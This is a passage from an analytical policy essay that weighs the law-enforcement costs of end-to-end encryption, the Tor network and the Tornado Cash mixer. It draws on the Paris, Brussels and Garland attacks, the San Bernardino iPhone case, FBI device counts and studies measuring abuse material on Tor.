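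The first physical evidence supported the critics. Police found a phone in a bin outside the Bataclan concert hall, where the attackers had killed most of their victims, and could read its contents. The Intercept (2015) reported that it held a map of the hall and an ordinary text message announcing that the attack was starting. Microsoft's general counsel later told Congress that his company had given the French police the attackers' email within 45 minutes. emptywheel's *What Claims Did the Intelligence Community Make about the Paris Attack* (2016) inferred from this that the email was not encrypted. Reason magazine concluded within weeks that the attacks apparently had nothing to do with encryption.

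### The laptop in Brussels

That conclusion was premature. French police learned that someone had downloaded Telegram to the Bataclan phone seven hours before the attack, but recovered no messages from the app. In March 2016 the French interior minister, Bernard Cazeneuve, told American reporters that all the previous year's attacks had involved encrypted phones or computers. He also said the Paris plotters had exchanged encrypted messages that French intelligence could not detect.

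Much better evidence came from a laptop that Belgian police recovered after Islamic State bombers killed 32 people in Brussels on 22 March 2016. *The Islamic State's External Operations and the French-Belgian Nexus* (Brisard and Jackson, 2016), published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes its contents. A folder called "November 13" held files on the groups that attacked Paris and on other groups, one of them apparently meant for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The laptop also held messages between Najim Laachraoui, who made the bombs for both attacks, and Osama Atar, a Belgian commander in Syria known as Abu Ahmad. European officials considered this hard evidence of Atar's part in both plots, according to PBS's *U.S. Identifies Key Player in ISIS Attacks on Europe*.

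Laachraoui's messages would have revealed a great deal to anyone reading them as he sent them. According to ProPublica's *ISIS via WhatsApp*, he spent the four months between the attacks hiding in Brussels and writing to Atar through Telegram and similar tools. He reported that he and half a dozen other fugitives had split up among three safe houses. He asked militants in Syria to test chemical mixtures for him, and he discussed striking France again during a football championship. After the cell lost its ammunition in a police raid on 15 March, he asked what to do, and his commanders told him to attack with bombs alone. Although Laachraoui was among the most wanted men in Europe, Western spy agencies did not read any of these messages until after his death.

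In November 2015, officials made a claim they could not yet support, and some of their critics denied it more firmly than the evidence allowed. How much encryption contributed to the Paris attacks is less clear. Officials told ProPublica that the plot had involved little direction from Syria. Two coordinators ran it from Brussels by phone, and the attackers changed disposable phones to avoid detection. Nearly all of the attackers had also returned to Europe on forged Syrian passports, some despite being on watchlists, which an encryption back door would not have detected.

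In the Brussels case, Telegram itself may have been part of the obstacle for police. It encrypts end to end only the chats that users set up as secret, and it stores the rest on its own servers. Unless we know which kind Laachraoui used, it is hard to tell whether police needed a way around encryption or only the company's cooperation.

### The San Bernardino iPhone

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The next day the FBI seized an iPhone 5c that Farook's employer had issued to him. He had locked it with a numeric passcode.

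Numeric passcodes are weak if an investigator can guess freely. An iPhone takes about 80 milliseconds to check a guess, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes takes about 13 minutes and trying all the six-digit ones takes about 22 hours. Trying every six-character code made of lower-case letters and digits would take more than five years. Apple protected short codes by making the phone wait longer after each wrong guess and, if the owner chose, erase its data after ten. The FBI could not risk erasing the data, so on 16 February 2016 federal prosecutors obtained a court order, without Apple present, requiring the company to help get past these protections.

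Apple asked the court to withdraw the order, arguing that bypassing the phone's security could undermine security for all its users. The FBI answered that it wanted help with one phone. On 21 March, before the judge had ruled, prosecutors told the court that an outside party had shown them another way to unlock the phone, and a week later they said the FBI had the data. Comey suggested that the FBI had paid more than $1.3 million, though other officials later said it was less than $1 million. According to Fortune (2016), the FBI could reuse the method on any iPhone 5c running the same software without paying again, which supports Apple's argument that a method for unlocking one phone would also unlock many others.

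Investigators found little on the phone. Business Insider's *It turns out there was nothing substantial on the San Bernardino iPhone* cites a CBS News report that "nothing of real significance" had turned up, and notes that the local police chief had predicted this in February. Comey had never promised a breakthrough. The search still had some value, because the FBI could not account for 18 minutes of the couple's movements after the shooting. According to BGR's *What The FBI Found On The San Bernardino iPhone*, investigators were persuaded by what they found that the couple had not used the phone to contact anyone else. Fortune (2016) reasonably pointed out that this was also a finding, since an accomplice at large would have been a serious danger. However, the couple had destroyed their own phones, which neither Apple nor a law could have recovered.

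Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, had worried that subordinates had hidden a way into the phone while she and Comey were telling Congress that none existed. *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, cleared the FBI of giving false testimony because the bureau had no method when Comey testified on 9 February and 1 March 2016. But it also found that the FBI had not looked everywhere for one before going to court.

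One unit opened phones for criminal cases, and another hacked devices for national security work. The head of the hacking unit believed that a long-standing policy barred his classified tools from criminal cases, so he stayed out until a managers' meeting on 11 February, when a superior asked whether "anyone" had "any kind of solution". He then called his contractors, one of whom he already knew had finished almost 90 percent of a method for that model and set it aside. Five days after the meeting, prosecutors applied for the order on the premise that only Apple could help. The contractor finished the work and came forward on 16 March.

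The head of the unit for criminal cases was unhappy with this success. He told investigators he had been frustrated that the case against Apple could no longer go forward, and had asked his colleague, "Why did you do that for?" Hess said the phone was the "poster child" for the going-dark problem and feared the unit head had stayed silent to win a favourable court ruling. The Inspector General found no proof that anyone had concealed an existing method, but concluded that the unit head might not have wanted to research every solution. The FBI disputed part of the account, saying the contractor had finished on its own initiative. Even if that is right, prosecutors needed to know about the contractor's progress before they told a judge that Apple's help was necessary.

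### Counting locked phones

After San Bernardino, the FBI moved from arguing about a single case to citing the total number of devices it could not open. Comey's successor, Christopher Wray, said in January 2018 that the bureau had been unable to open 7,775 devices in the previous fiscal year despite having legal authority. He added that each was tied to "a specific subject, a specific defendant, a specific victim, a specific threat", according to ABA Journal's *FBI overestimated the number of encrypted phones*.

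In May the Washington Post revealed that the number was wrong. The FBI had counted too many phones from three separate databases and blamed programming errors, according to the Associated Press' *FBI overstated encryption problem with cell phones* (2018). The true total was probably between 1,000 and 2,000, and one internal estimate put it near 1,200, which would make the public figure more than six times the true total. Meyer (2018) noted in *The FBI Said Phone Encryption Was Stymying It in Almost 8,000 Cases* that the bureau had realised its mistake about a month before the story appeared. Human Rights Watch (2018) complained to the Inspector General that Attorney General Jeff Sessions had kept using the old figure after the FBI learned of the mistake.

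FBI officials said that encryption remained a problem whatever the number, and 1,200 locked phones is not trivial. But neither total shows how many investigations failed. Denning and Baugh had urged the government in 1997 to record outcomes as well as numbers.

### Garland and the plots directed by message

The most troubling American example came before Paris, on 3 May 2015, when two men with assault rifles opened fire at a contest for cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad in Garland, Texas. They wounded an officer before another officer shot them dead. Comey told the Senate that one of them, Elton Simpson, had exchanged 109 messages with a terrorist overseas shortly before the attack. The FBI never learned what they contained. Simpson had been in touch with Junaid Hussain, a British planner for the Islamic State in Syria, through Twitter and Surespot, an end-to-end encrypted app.

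In Garland, unlike in San Bernardino, the messages existed, one party to them was a known planner of attacks, and they were sent while there was still time to act. Nobody can show that reading them would have stopped the attack, because the FBI would also have needed to be watching Simpson's messages that morning and to understand them quickly. Still, encryption plausibly denied investigators a real chance to stop it.

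Hussain did the same with others. Ryan Pereira's *Shining Light on the "Going Dark" Phenomenon* (2021) describes how Hussain and other planners found sympathisers on social media, moved them to encrypted apps, and then chose targets and weapons for them. Hussain told Munir Abdulkader to behead a soldier at home, film it, and then attack a police station. Brisard and Jackson describe a European case in which planners taught an Algerian student, Sid Ahmed Ghlam, to use PGP, told him in encrypted messages to attack a crowded church in France, and sent him to a car containing weapons. According to UPI (2017), intelligence sources said that Anis Amri, who killed 12 people at a Berlin Christmas market in December 2016, had been in contact with the Islamic State's security service over Telegram at least once. One analyst thought the case had the hallmarks of remote planning but cautioned that much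 was still unknown.

Pereira also tried to measure how common such plots were. He used court records and news reports to list 181 American residents whom prosecutors charged over support for the Islamic State, or who died attacking for it, between 2015 and 2019. Nearly a quarter had used encrypted messaging apps. At least 13 had been in contact with planners abroad. Four of those 13 plots turned violent, and the police stopped the other nine before any violence. Undercover agents or informants had dealt with at least 64 percent of the 181, and tips from relatives and other outsiders had exposed about 17 percent.

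Pereira acknowledges that some suspects probably used encryption without a court document mentioning it, and that anyone who hid successfully is missing from his list. The four directed attacks killed fewer than one person each on average, while 14 attacks by people merely inspired by the group killed 73. Pereira suggests that contact with planners may not have been worth the risk of detection. But two shootings, at San Bernardino and at a nightclub in Orlando, account for 86 percent of those 73 deaths, so the average is a poor guide to a typical attacker. Europe also had far deadlier directed attacks, though its attackers had usually trained in Syria first.

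### What attackers and police use instead

A terrorist who loses access to one encrypted app has many others to choose from. Some come from companies outside American or European jurisdiction, and programmers can build new ones from published source code. Al-Qaeda did this in 2007 with Mujahideen Secrets, which put a simpler interface on PGP. Terrorists can also use disposable phones or meet in person, neither of which requires encryption software.

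Yet many plotters handled these substitutes badly. Reda Hame, a French recruit, learned an elaborate method of hiding messages inside encrypted files but forgot the passwords and the names of the websites he was supposed to use. Tyler Vilus, on his way to attack France, sent his commander an unencrypted text message from a Turkish detention centre, and American agencies helped the French retrieve it. A rule about default settings might have caught plotters as careless as these.

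Investigators also have alternatives to breaking encryption. Italian police could not decrypt a WhatsApp voice message urging a man near Milan to blow himself up, but they heard it when he played it in his car, where they had hidden a microphone. British officers tricked a suspect, Junead Khan, into handing over his unlocked iPhone just before they arrested him. Even when messages are encrypted, police can often see metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when. Investigators found Atar's Turkish phone number on one of the Paris suicide bombers and in the phone of Adel Haddadi, an Algerian whom Atar had sent to join the attack. The number linked both men to Atar, their commander.

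Hacking a phone gives investigators the fullest access, because they can read messages before the app encrypts them or after it decrypts them. British agents reportedly posed as supporters on Surespot and sent Junaid Hussain a link that infected his phone. They could then follow his movements, and an American drone killed him in August 2015. In 2020 French and Dutch police put malware on phones from EncroChat, a company popular with organised criminals, and read users' messages for weeks.

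These methods are expensive and can fail. Jim Baker, who was the FBI's top lawyer during the Apple dispute and has since come to favour strong encryption, told Pereira that an ordinary software update can end a hack. Following one suspect around the clock may take 30 to 40 people, and the FBI could reportedly do that for only 5 to 10 percent of the 1,000 people it considered most at risk of turning to violence. Informants can also alarm a suspect into acting early. The value of a tip depends on how investigators handle it. In 2014 the father of Ahmad Khan Rahami told the authorities he feared his son was a terrorist, but the FBI found no clear evidence and closed its assessment. Two years later, Rahami's bombs injured 34 people in New York and New Jersey.

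### Measuring the effect

Statistics on ordinary crime are better than those on terrorism. The US federal courts' annual Wiretap Report has long recorded how often police encountered encryption and whether they got past it. EPIC's *FBI Overstated Number of Encrypted Devices it Could Not Access Last Year* (2018) used these figures to put the FBI's claims in proportion.

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Wiretaps in which police met encryption | Of these, not deciphered |
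|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3,168 | 125 | 101 |
| 2019 | 3,225 | 464 | 438 |

In 2012 police reported only four wiretaps that encryption defeated. Such cases rose to about 3 percent of wiretaps in 2016 and almost 14 percent in 2019, so the older argument that encryption rarely hinders wiretaps has not held up. These figures may understate the problem, because they omit national security wiretaps and police may not request a wiretap they expect to be useless. They may also overstate it, because a wiretap that encounters some encrypted messages may still capture useful calls. Drug cases account for far more of these wiretaps than terrorism does.

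Pieter Hartel and Rolf van Wegberg's *Going Dark?* (2021) used published Dutch criminal judgments to compare the outcomes of cases in which offenders had relied on encrypted communication with those of other cases. Prosecutors appeared to be as successful when offenders had used encryption as when they had not. This is good evidence that encryption does not usually ruin a case that reaches court, at least in a country whose police have hacked or seized several encrypted phone networks.

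It is weaker evidence about investigations that never reach court. Suppose police open 100 investigations that involve encryption and 100 that don't, and abandon 60 of the first group and 20 of the second. If 90 percent of the remaining cases end in conviction, the conviction rate is the same in both groups, but there are 36 convictions in the first and 72 in the second. That difference would not show up in a study of judgments. Dutch courts also publish only some of their judgments, and these may not be typical.

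### Terrorism and the test of marginal risk

According to Pereira's figures, known directed attacks in the United States killed fewer than four people between 2015 and 2019. Even a rule that made every message from planners readable could hardly have saved more lives than that in those attacks. It might have helped uncover other plots, and the nine plots that police stopped could have been worse. But the American record does not support a claim that encryption enabled many deaths.

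Brussels is the strongest case for the officials. An earlier plot by the same network, based in the Belgian town of Verviers, offers a partial comparison. Abdelhamid Abaaoud, who later led the Paris attackers, directed it from Greece and communicated extensively with his men in Belgium, who suspected they were under surveillance. Belgian commandos raided them in January 2015 before they could attack. Fourteen months later, police could not read Laachraoui's messages, and 32 people died in Brussels. Two plots are weak evidence, especially as the second cell was larger and more experienced, but they suggest that s, the fraction of the harm that would have happened anyway with a substitute, was well below 1 for a fugitive who needed regular advice from Syria.

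The case for a general back door is weakest on e, the share of the group's messages that a rule would open. An American law would not have bound Telegram, which Laachraoui mainly used. The Islamic State already distrusted Western apps and issued guides to avoiding surveillance. A law would have caught some careless followers, as supporters of key escrow had expected, but the people most capable of killing dozens were the most likely to change apps. Terrorism is a real harm, but a general back door is therefore a doubtful remedy. Hacking particular phones has a much better record against terrorism and leaves everyone else's messages alone.

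### From terrorists to child abusers

Terrorist attacks continued to prompt demands for access. In 2017 the British home secretary, Amber Rudd, asked companies for more help with encrypted messages after Khalid Masood used WhatsApp shortly before his attack in Westminster. By the end of the decade, though, terrorism was becoming less central to the argument. In October 2019 the American attorney general, William Barr, and his British and Australian counterparts asked Facebook not to extend end-to-end encryption across its messaging services without a means of lawful access. Their letter mentioned terrorism but focused on the sexual abuse of children. In 2018 Facebook had made 16.8 million reports of suspected abuse material to the American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The centre estimated that encryption would eliminate 12 million reports a year.

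This argument is stronger in one respect. Companies find much of this material by automatically comparing pictures with known images, which they cannot do on their servers if they cannot see the pictures. This scanning can provide a first lead when the police suspect no one, so informants and hacking are poor substitutes for it. WhatsApp, which cannot read its users' messages, still made more than a million reports in 2023, using complaints from users and unencrypted material such as profile pictures, but Facebook made nearly 18 million.

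A count of reports has the same weakness as the count of locked phones. Facebook found that more than 90 percent of the material it reported in two months of 2020 was the same as, or very similar to, material it had already reported, and that copies of six videos made up over half. Twelve million lost reports would therefore mean far fewer than 12 million lost investigations, though some of the lost reports could have led police to a child who was still being abused.

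The European Commission proposed a law in May 2022 that would have let authorities order messaging services to detect child sexual abuse material, including in encrypted chats. In practice, an app would have to check each picture on the user's phone before encrypting it. Critics, who called the proposal "chat control", argued that such a checker could later look for other things and that even a small error rate would overwhelm the police. If an app checked 10 billion messages a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would produce 10,000 false alarms daily. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. The member states disagreed until November 2025, when they settled on a position without compulsory scanning and took it into negotiations with the Parliament.

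The Commission has pursued police access separately. Its June 2025 plan on lawful access to data promised a technology roadmap on encryption for 2026 and better decryption tools for Europol, the EU's police agency, from 2030. Such access would mostly help with ordinary organised crime, which is closer than terrorism to what the wiretap figures measure.

### Britain's order to Apple and the Salt Typhoon intrusions

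Britain took a more direct route. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted backups worldwide. The order came under the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, which forbids companies from revealing such orders. Apple instead withdrew its strongest backup encryption, Advanced Data Protection, from British users and challenged the order before a tribunal. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Less than two months later the Financial Times reported a new order, limited to British users' data.

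The first order harmed lawful users in Britain, who lost a protection against thieves and foreign spies. A criminal who knew about the change could stop backing up his phone to Apple, or use another service. Because of the secrecy, nobody outside government can check how many investigations the order would have helped, so the order is hard to accept on trust after the FBI's mistake over locked phones.

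Meanwhile, American officials had begun recommending encrypted messaging. In autumn 2024 news organisations reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several American telephone companies. They had reached systems the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps and obtained some calls and texts of people in politics and government. That December, officials from the FBI and from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, advised the public to use encrypted messaging. In written guidance, CISA told senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted communications.

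The intrusions support an old objection to key escrow, that spies will target any system built to give the police access. They do not show that every such system must fail, since the hackers also exploited ordinary weaknesses in badly maintained networks. The FBI recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, by which it means encryption that the company can open under a court order, unlike end-to-end encryption.

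## The Tor anonymity network

Police can often see who contacted whom even when messages are end-to-end encrypted, but Tor hides that as well. Officials have linked Tor to terrorists and, more often, to people who trade images of child sexual abuse.

### How Tor works and who paid for it

Tor's browser connects users through three relays, which are computers run by volunteers. It picks the relays from a public list and wraps each request in three layers of encryption, and each relay removes one layer. The operator of the first relay can see the user's internet address but not the destination, while the operator of the last can see the destination but not the user. In a 2014 talk, Gareth Owen, then a computer scientist at the University of Portsmouth, contrasted this with a VPN, a service that sends all of a customer's traffic through one company, which can therefore see both the user and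 the destination. One known weakness of Tor is that someone who watches both ends of the chain can match the timing and number of data packets and work out who is visiting what.

Most people use Tor to reach ordinary websites, but it also allows hidden sites, whose location is secret too. A hidden site's owner chooses a few relays to take messages for it and lists them in a directory that many relays share. A visitor looks up the site, picks another relay as a meeting point, and tells the site about it through one of the listed relays. Both then connect to the meeting point through separate chains of relays, so neither can locate the other. Researchers who run enough relays can count the directory lookups.

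*Infrastructural power* traces the method to the US Naval Research Laboratory, which wanted to communicate safely over networks that foreign governments controlled. If the Navy had been Tor's only user, all Tor traffic would have been recognisably the Navy's, so it needed other users to hide among. A nonprofit, the Tor Project, now maintains the software. *The Tor Dark Net* (Owen and Savage, 2015) reported that most of the project's money came from the US government, parts of which wanted people in censored countries to be able to read the open web.

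### Blocks and proposed blocks

In December 2015, three weeks after the Paris attacks, French security forces drafted proposals to ban public Wi-Fi and access to Tor, according to The Verge's *France considers blocking Tor and public Wi-Fi after Paris attacks* (2015). Prime Minister Manuel Valls soon ruled them out. The proposals look like guilt by association, since the known evidence about the attackers concerned disposable phones and Telegram, not Tor.

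Russia went further in December 2021, when its communications regulator blocked Tor's website and part of the network, accusing Tor of enabling access to illegal content (Reuters, *Russia blocks privacy service Tor, ratcheting up internet control*, 2021). Russia defines illegal content broadly. In 2025 the regulator blocked 155,600 items as child pornography and 170,300 for LGBTQ themes, while blocks on material about getting around censorship rose from about 7,000 to more than 93,000 (The Moscow Times, *Russia Blocks Record 1.3M Web Pages in 2025*, 2026). When the authorities cut off calls on Telegram and WhatsApp that August, they gave a different reason than they had for Tor, saying they aimed to prevent Russians' "involvement" in "sabotage and terrorist actions" (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

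The United States has not banned Tor, but in August 2026 it used counterterrorism powers to sanction a much smaller privacy service, Autistici/Inventati, an Italian collective that provided encrypted email, chat and web hosting. The US Treasury announced the sanctions in *Treasury Takes Action Against Violent Far-Left Terrorist Networks*. Within twelve days the collective's work ended after 25 years, according to TechRadar's *Infrastructure as a weapon*. The Treasury said the collective vetted its users for ideology and served the PKK, a Kurdish group on the American terrorist list. If that is true, the accusation goes beyond association, because the collective chose whom to help, which Tor's volunteers cannot do. But the Treasury named no attack that the services had made possible.

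Blocking Tor is possible but takes a lot of work. Owen and Savage describe how Chinese censors first blocked every relay on the public list. The Tor Project responded with bridges, unlisted relays that it hands out a few at a time. The censors then searched for traffic that looked like Tor's, and after the developers disguised it, they began connecting to suspicious servers to see whether they answered as relays. Owen and Savage expected only the most determined users to persist with a tool that failed most of the time. Members of an abuse forum are probably more determined than someone who wants to read foreign news, so a block is likely to deter more lawful users than criminals.

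### Sites, lookups and users

Published figures for the criminal share of Tor run from under 7 percent to over 80 percent, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

For *Cryptopolitik and the Darknet*, Moore and Rid (2016) used a program that followed links between hidden sites and found 5,205 live ones. They set aside almost half as empty or nearly so, and classed 57 percent of the remaining 2,723 as illicit, with drugs and illicit finance the largest groups. Europol (2016) mentioned research that put the illicit share at almost 30 percent, which matches Moore and Rid's numbers if the excluded sites are counted in the total. Ungothep (2016), a critic on Tor's mailing list, objected that the addresses came from public indexes, so the sample would miss sites whose owners did not want to be found.

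Owen ran 40 Tor relays for six months in 2014 and counted lookups of hidden sites. He then sorted the surviving sites by hand, using only their text because downloading the images could have been a crime. Abuse sites were 2 percent of the hidden sites but drew more than 80 percent of the lookups. The result shook him, and The Independent's *Dark net used almost entirely for paedophilia sites, according to new study* reports that he told Wired he had previously thought the dark net "a good thing".

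The Tor Project replied that most sites had vanished before Owen examined them, so abuse sites might last longer than others. In *Some thoughts on Hidden Services*, it added that opening a hundred sites for a second each takes about a hundred lookups, while spending hours on one site takes about one. A fault in older versions of Tor also inflated the lookup count for sites that were often offline. Owen warned that he could not tell people from machines, including the programs that police and child protection groups use to monitor abuse sites.

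These objections weaken the 80 percent figure but don't refute it. One abuse site received about 168,000 lookups a day, against about 8,000 for the drug market Silk Road, and a monitoring program would typically make one lookup a day per server. But the figure never supported the claim, which Tor's developers found circulating that week, that 80 percent of Tor's traffic was child pornography, because hidden sites accounted for only about 1.5 percent of the traffic.

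The third measurement, by Jardine, Lindner and Owen, under his later name of Owenson, counted users. It appeared in *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network* (2020). The first relay in a Tor connection receives the user's address, which indicates the country. From data collected at such relays, they estimated that on an average day in an average country 6.7 percent of Tor users went to hidden sites. The share was 7.8 percent in countries that the research group Freedom House rates free, 6.7 percent in partly free ones and 4.8 percent in those it rates not free. These are averages over countries, so a small country counts as much as a large one. They also don't measure crime directly, since Facebook has a hidden site and criminals also use Tor on the ordinary web.

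| Study | What it divides | Result | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Rid | Illicit sites by hidden sites with readable content | 57% | What do people publish on hidden sites? |
| Owen and Savage | Lookups of abuse sites by lookups of all classified hidden websites | Over 80% | What do visitors to hidden sites look for? |
| Jardine, Lindner and Owenson | Users who reach hidden sites by all Tor users | 6.7% | How many Tor users could hidden-site crime involve? |

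The last two can both be right, as a rough calculation shows. Tor was usually estimated to have two million daily users in 2015. Assuming that 6.7 percent of them, or 134,000, visited hidden sites and each made the same number of lookups, 80 percent of lookups would mean about 107,000 people seeking abuse sites, or 5.4 percent of Tor's users. If people seeking abuse sites each made 20 times as many lookups as other visitors, there would be about 22,000 of them, or 1.1 percent, which is still a dreadful number of people. Mani, Wilson-Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Tor Usage with Privacy-Preserving Measurement*, put daily users at about eight million, which would quadruple the head counts without changing the percentages. They also found that about 90 percent of lookups were for invalid addresses, so lookups are a poor guide to numbers of people.

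Site counts are the least useful of the three, because one person can create any number of sites. In Operation Alice, German-led police found that a single platform ran more than 373,000 fraudulent sites advertising abuse material and criminal services, according to ITPro's *Dark web platforms taken down in international operation*. A site count would treat that platform as more than 373,000 sellers. Counts also depend on how thoroughly people search. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation's *Commercial Dark Web URL Analysis* listed 705 dark web addresses with abuse imagery, while a project that Tampere University describes found 50,000 hidden domains spreading such imagery.

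The share of users is the relevant figure for a government that wants to block Tor entirely, because a block would also affect the more than nine in ten users who never visit a hidden site on an ordinary day. For a proposal to abolish hidden sites but keep anonymous browsing, the figure for lookups matters more, and it is much less favourable to Tor. But all three figures are shares of some part of Tor, so none of them measures u, the share of the harm in which abusers use Tor, or s, the fraction of that harm that would happen anyway.

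### What Tor adds for child abusers

For *Uncovering and Overcoming Offender Tactics for Distributing Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), Barker, Neufeld and colleagues read posts on 15 hidden forums, some with hundreds of thousands of registered members. The members mostly stored abuse images on ordinary file-hosting websites and used the forums to exchange links, passwords and advice on avoiding the police. The researchers' employer, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, reports a similar pattern in *CSAM distribution on Tor is not inevitable*. Since 2017, its software has found 2.9 million images and videos on hidden sites themselves and 29.9 million on ordinary websites that hidden sites linked to.

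The Centre says that distribution on this scale would be impossible without the forums. It offers no comparison to prove that, and abusers also use peer-to-peer networks and Freenet, another anonymity network. But a forum that keeps its members for years while the police cannot find its server is hard to replace on the ordinary web. Tor very probably adds to this harm, whereas France could not show in 2015 that it added to terrorism.

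There are remedies short of abolishing hidden sites. Barker's team recall that one French file host, run by the telecoms company Free, held nearly half of the 5.4 million images the Centre had detected by 2020. Days after the Centre publicised this, Free deleted the files the Centre had reported and limited uploads to its own internet customers. Search engines can also limit access. Nurmi, Paju and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users*, found that 21 of the 26 most visited Tor search engines returned abuse material. In their survey of people who had searched for it, 48 percent of those who answered the question about stopping said they wanted to. Three search engines now answer such searches only with links to self-help programmes.

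The Tor Project could also build a block on known abuse sites into its software, as Owen and Savage pointed out. It has refused, fearing that governments would then ask it to block other things. The Centre had sent the Project more than 19,000 notices and told The Guardian in 2025 that the Project had done nothing. The fear is reasonable, given what Russia calls illegal, but it concerns later requests rather than this one. Because new addresses are free, a blocklist would need constant updating, but it might still cut traffic to the largest forums.

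### What Tor adds for terrorists

Researchers have found little use of Tor by terrorists. Moore and Rid classed 140 of the hidden sites they studied as extremist, about 5 percent of those with content, and found fewer than a handful of active Islamist ones. Owen and Savage sorted hidden sites into 22 categories, none of them for extremism. Hidden sites are a poor way to reach an audience with propaganda because they are slow, unreliable and hard to find by chance. The Islamic State's planners relied on Twitter and messaging apps instead. When the group put its propaganda archive on a hidden site in November 2015, hackers soon replaced it with an advertisement for an online pharmacy.

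A survey of public sites would miss a private site run by a small cell. Owen and Savage found that 0.6 percent of hidden services could be reached only with a secret, and their contents are unknown. Such a survey would also miss a plotter who used Tor's browser to read about bombs on the ordinary web.

One attack did depend on a hidden site. In July 2016 an 18-year-old with far-right views killed nine people in Munich with a pistol he had bought through a hidden forum, and a court later sentenced the seller to seven years in prison. An isolated teenager in a country with strict gun laws might not have found a seller elsewhere. A single case cannot justify a ban on Tor, but it would support putting police on forums that sell guns.

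### Police work on hidden sites

Police have acted against many dark net sites without a ban on Tor. In Operation Onymous, in November 2014, forces from 21 countries seized 619 hidden addresses, shut 33 prominent markets and forums, and arrested 17 people. Europol (2015) estimated that the seized sites had 37 percent of the dark net market. Customers and sellers moved to the surviving markets, and a year later Europol acknowledged that the trade had recovered.

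Operations against users have done more lasting damage. Operation Alice identified 440 customers. In early 2015 the FBI seized Playpen, a hidden abuse forum, and ran it for about two weeks while sending visitors software that reported their real IP addresses. The bureau later counted at least 350 arrests in the United States and 548 abroad. *Policing the Dark Web* (Chertoff and Jardine, 2021) examines the legal disputes that followed. A single magistrate's warrant had covered computers everywhere, some judges excluded the evidence, and the FBI had kept an abuse site running to catch its users.

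### The dissident

Tor's defenders usually cite its use by dissidents, a claim that needs the same checks. *Tor, what is it good for?* (Jardine, 2016) tested whether repression drives people to Tor and found that use was highest in very repressive and very free countries. The 2020 figures show that users in unfree countries visit hidden sites less often, which fits the idea that they mainly want the open web. Reading the open web is not dissent, however, and Mani's team found that about 10 percent of the sites people reached through Tor were Amazon's.

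Many people in censored countries could use a VPN instead of Tor, and for someone who only wants to read a blocked news site it may work just as well. A VPN is a poor substitute for an activist whose government can pressure the company that runs it. The number of users in that position is as uncertain as the number of abusers, but it matters less than what happens to them if they are caught. They mostly need anonymous browsing, so the defence of hidden sites has to rest on the needs of a smaller group, such as people who publish banned blogs or pass documents to journalists.

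The 2020 study also complicates the case for blocking Tor in free countries. Tech4Humanity Lab's *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*, by one of the study's co-authors, argues that free countries suffer more of Tor's potential harm while people elsewhere get a disproportionate share of the benefit. Volunteers in Europe and North America run most of the relays, so a ban there would also cut off users in Russia and Iran.

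## Tornado Cash and claims about terrorist finance in cryptocurrency

Most cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public blockchain, which lists the addresses of the sender and recipient instead of their names. Anyone who learns who owns an address, including a thief looking for a rich victim, can see its payments. Mixers hide the connection between sender and recipient, which protects users' privacy but also makes mixers useful for moving stolen money.

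In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, mainly because North Korean hackers used it. In October 2023 members of Congress called for tighter control of cryptocurrency after press reports that Hamas and an allied group had used it to raise more than $130 million.

### How Tornado Cash works

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, in this case Ethereum, that run automatically when someone sends them a request. Each of its pools accepts one fixed amount, such as 100 Ether (Ethereum's currency). A user deposits 100 Ether along with a scrambled form of a secret that the user's software generated. Later, the user asks the pool to pay 100 Ether to a new address and includes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the user knows the secret behind one of the deposits without revealing which one.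 The contract checks the proof, pays out, and records a code that stops anyone from withdrawing the same deposit twice.

All the deposits in a pool are the same size, so an observer who sees 100 Ether come out cannot tell whose it was. The protection depends on the number of other users. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the appeals court ruling on the sanctions, Judge Don Willett pointed out that a lone depositor would be easy to trace and that even five depositors make tracing harder. By the same logic, a thief making many deposits needs many other users to hide among. If a thief made 900 of the 1,000 deposits in a pool, any given withdrawal would be 90 percent likely to be his, and the mixer would hide very little.

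Withdrawing to a new address requires an Ethereum transaction fee, which the new address has no money to pay, and sending it money from the old address would reveal the connection. Third parties called relayers therefore pay the fee and deduct it, plus their own charge, from the withdrawal. Most relayers pass on part of their charge to people who have locked up TORN, the project's own token, to vote on the project's affairs.

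The developers uploaded the contracts in 2019 and could at first change them. According to Willett, they gave up that power in 2020 in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, after which nobody could alter or remove at least twenty of the contracts, including the pools. TORN holders can vote on optional features but not on the pools. Even if the developers closed their website, anyone who knew how could still use the pools directly.

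This permanence can also hurt users, because nobody can repair the old pools. In December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the network, warned that today's computers could attack a cryptographic system on which Tornado Cash relies (Abrams, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, 2026). The foundation urged users to withdraw their money, which CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) put at about $444 million.

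### Lazarus and the sanctions of August 2022

The Lazarus Group is a team of hackers working for the North Korean state. In March 2022 it stole about $620 million from Ronin, a service that moves cryptocurrency between blockchains. When the U.S. Treasury (2022) announced its sanctions on 8 August, it said that more than $455 million stolen by Lazarus had gone through Tornado Cash, which would be nearly three quarters of the amount taken from Ronin. It said that more than $96 million from a theft that June and at least $7.8 million from one six days before the announcement had also gone through Tornado Cash.

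Willett wrote that North Korea, whose government stole these large sums, spends the laundered money on nuclear weapons and missiles. According to figures he quoted, the share of its stolen cryptocurrency that went through mixers of all kinds rose from 21 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2020 and more than 65 percent in 2021. In the formula, u was high and rising.

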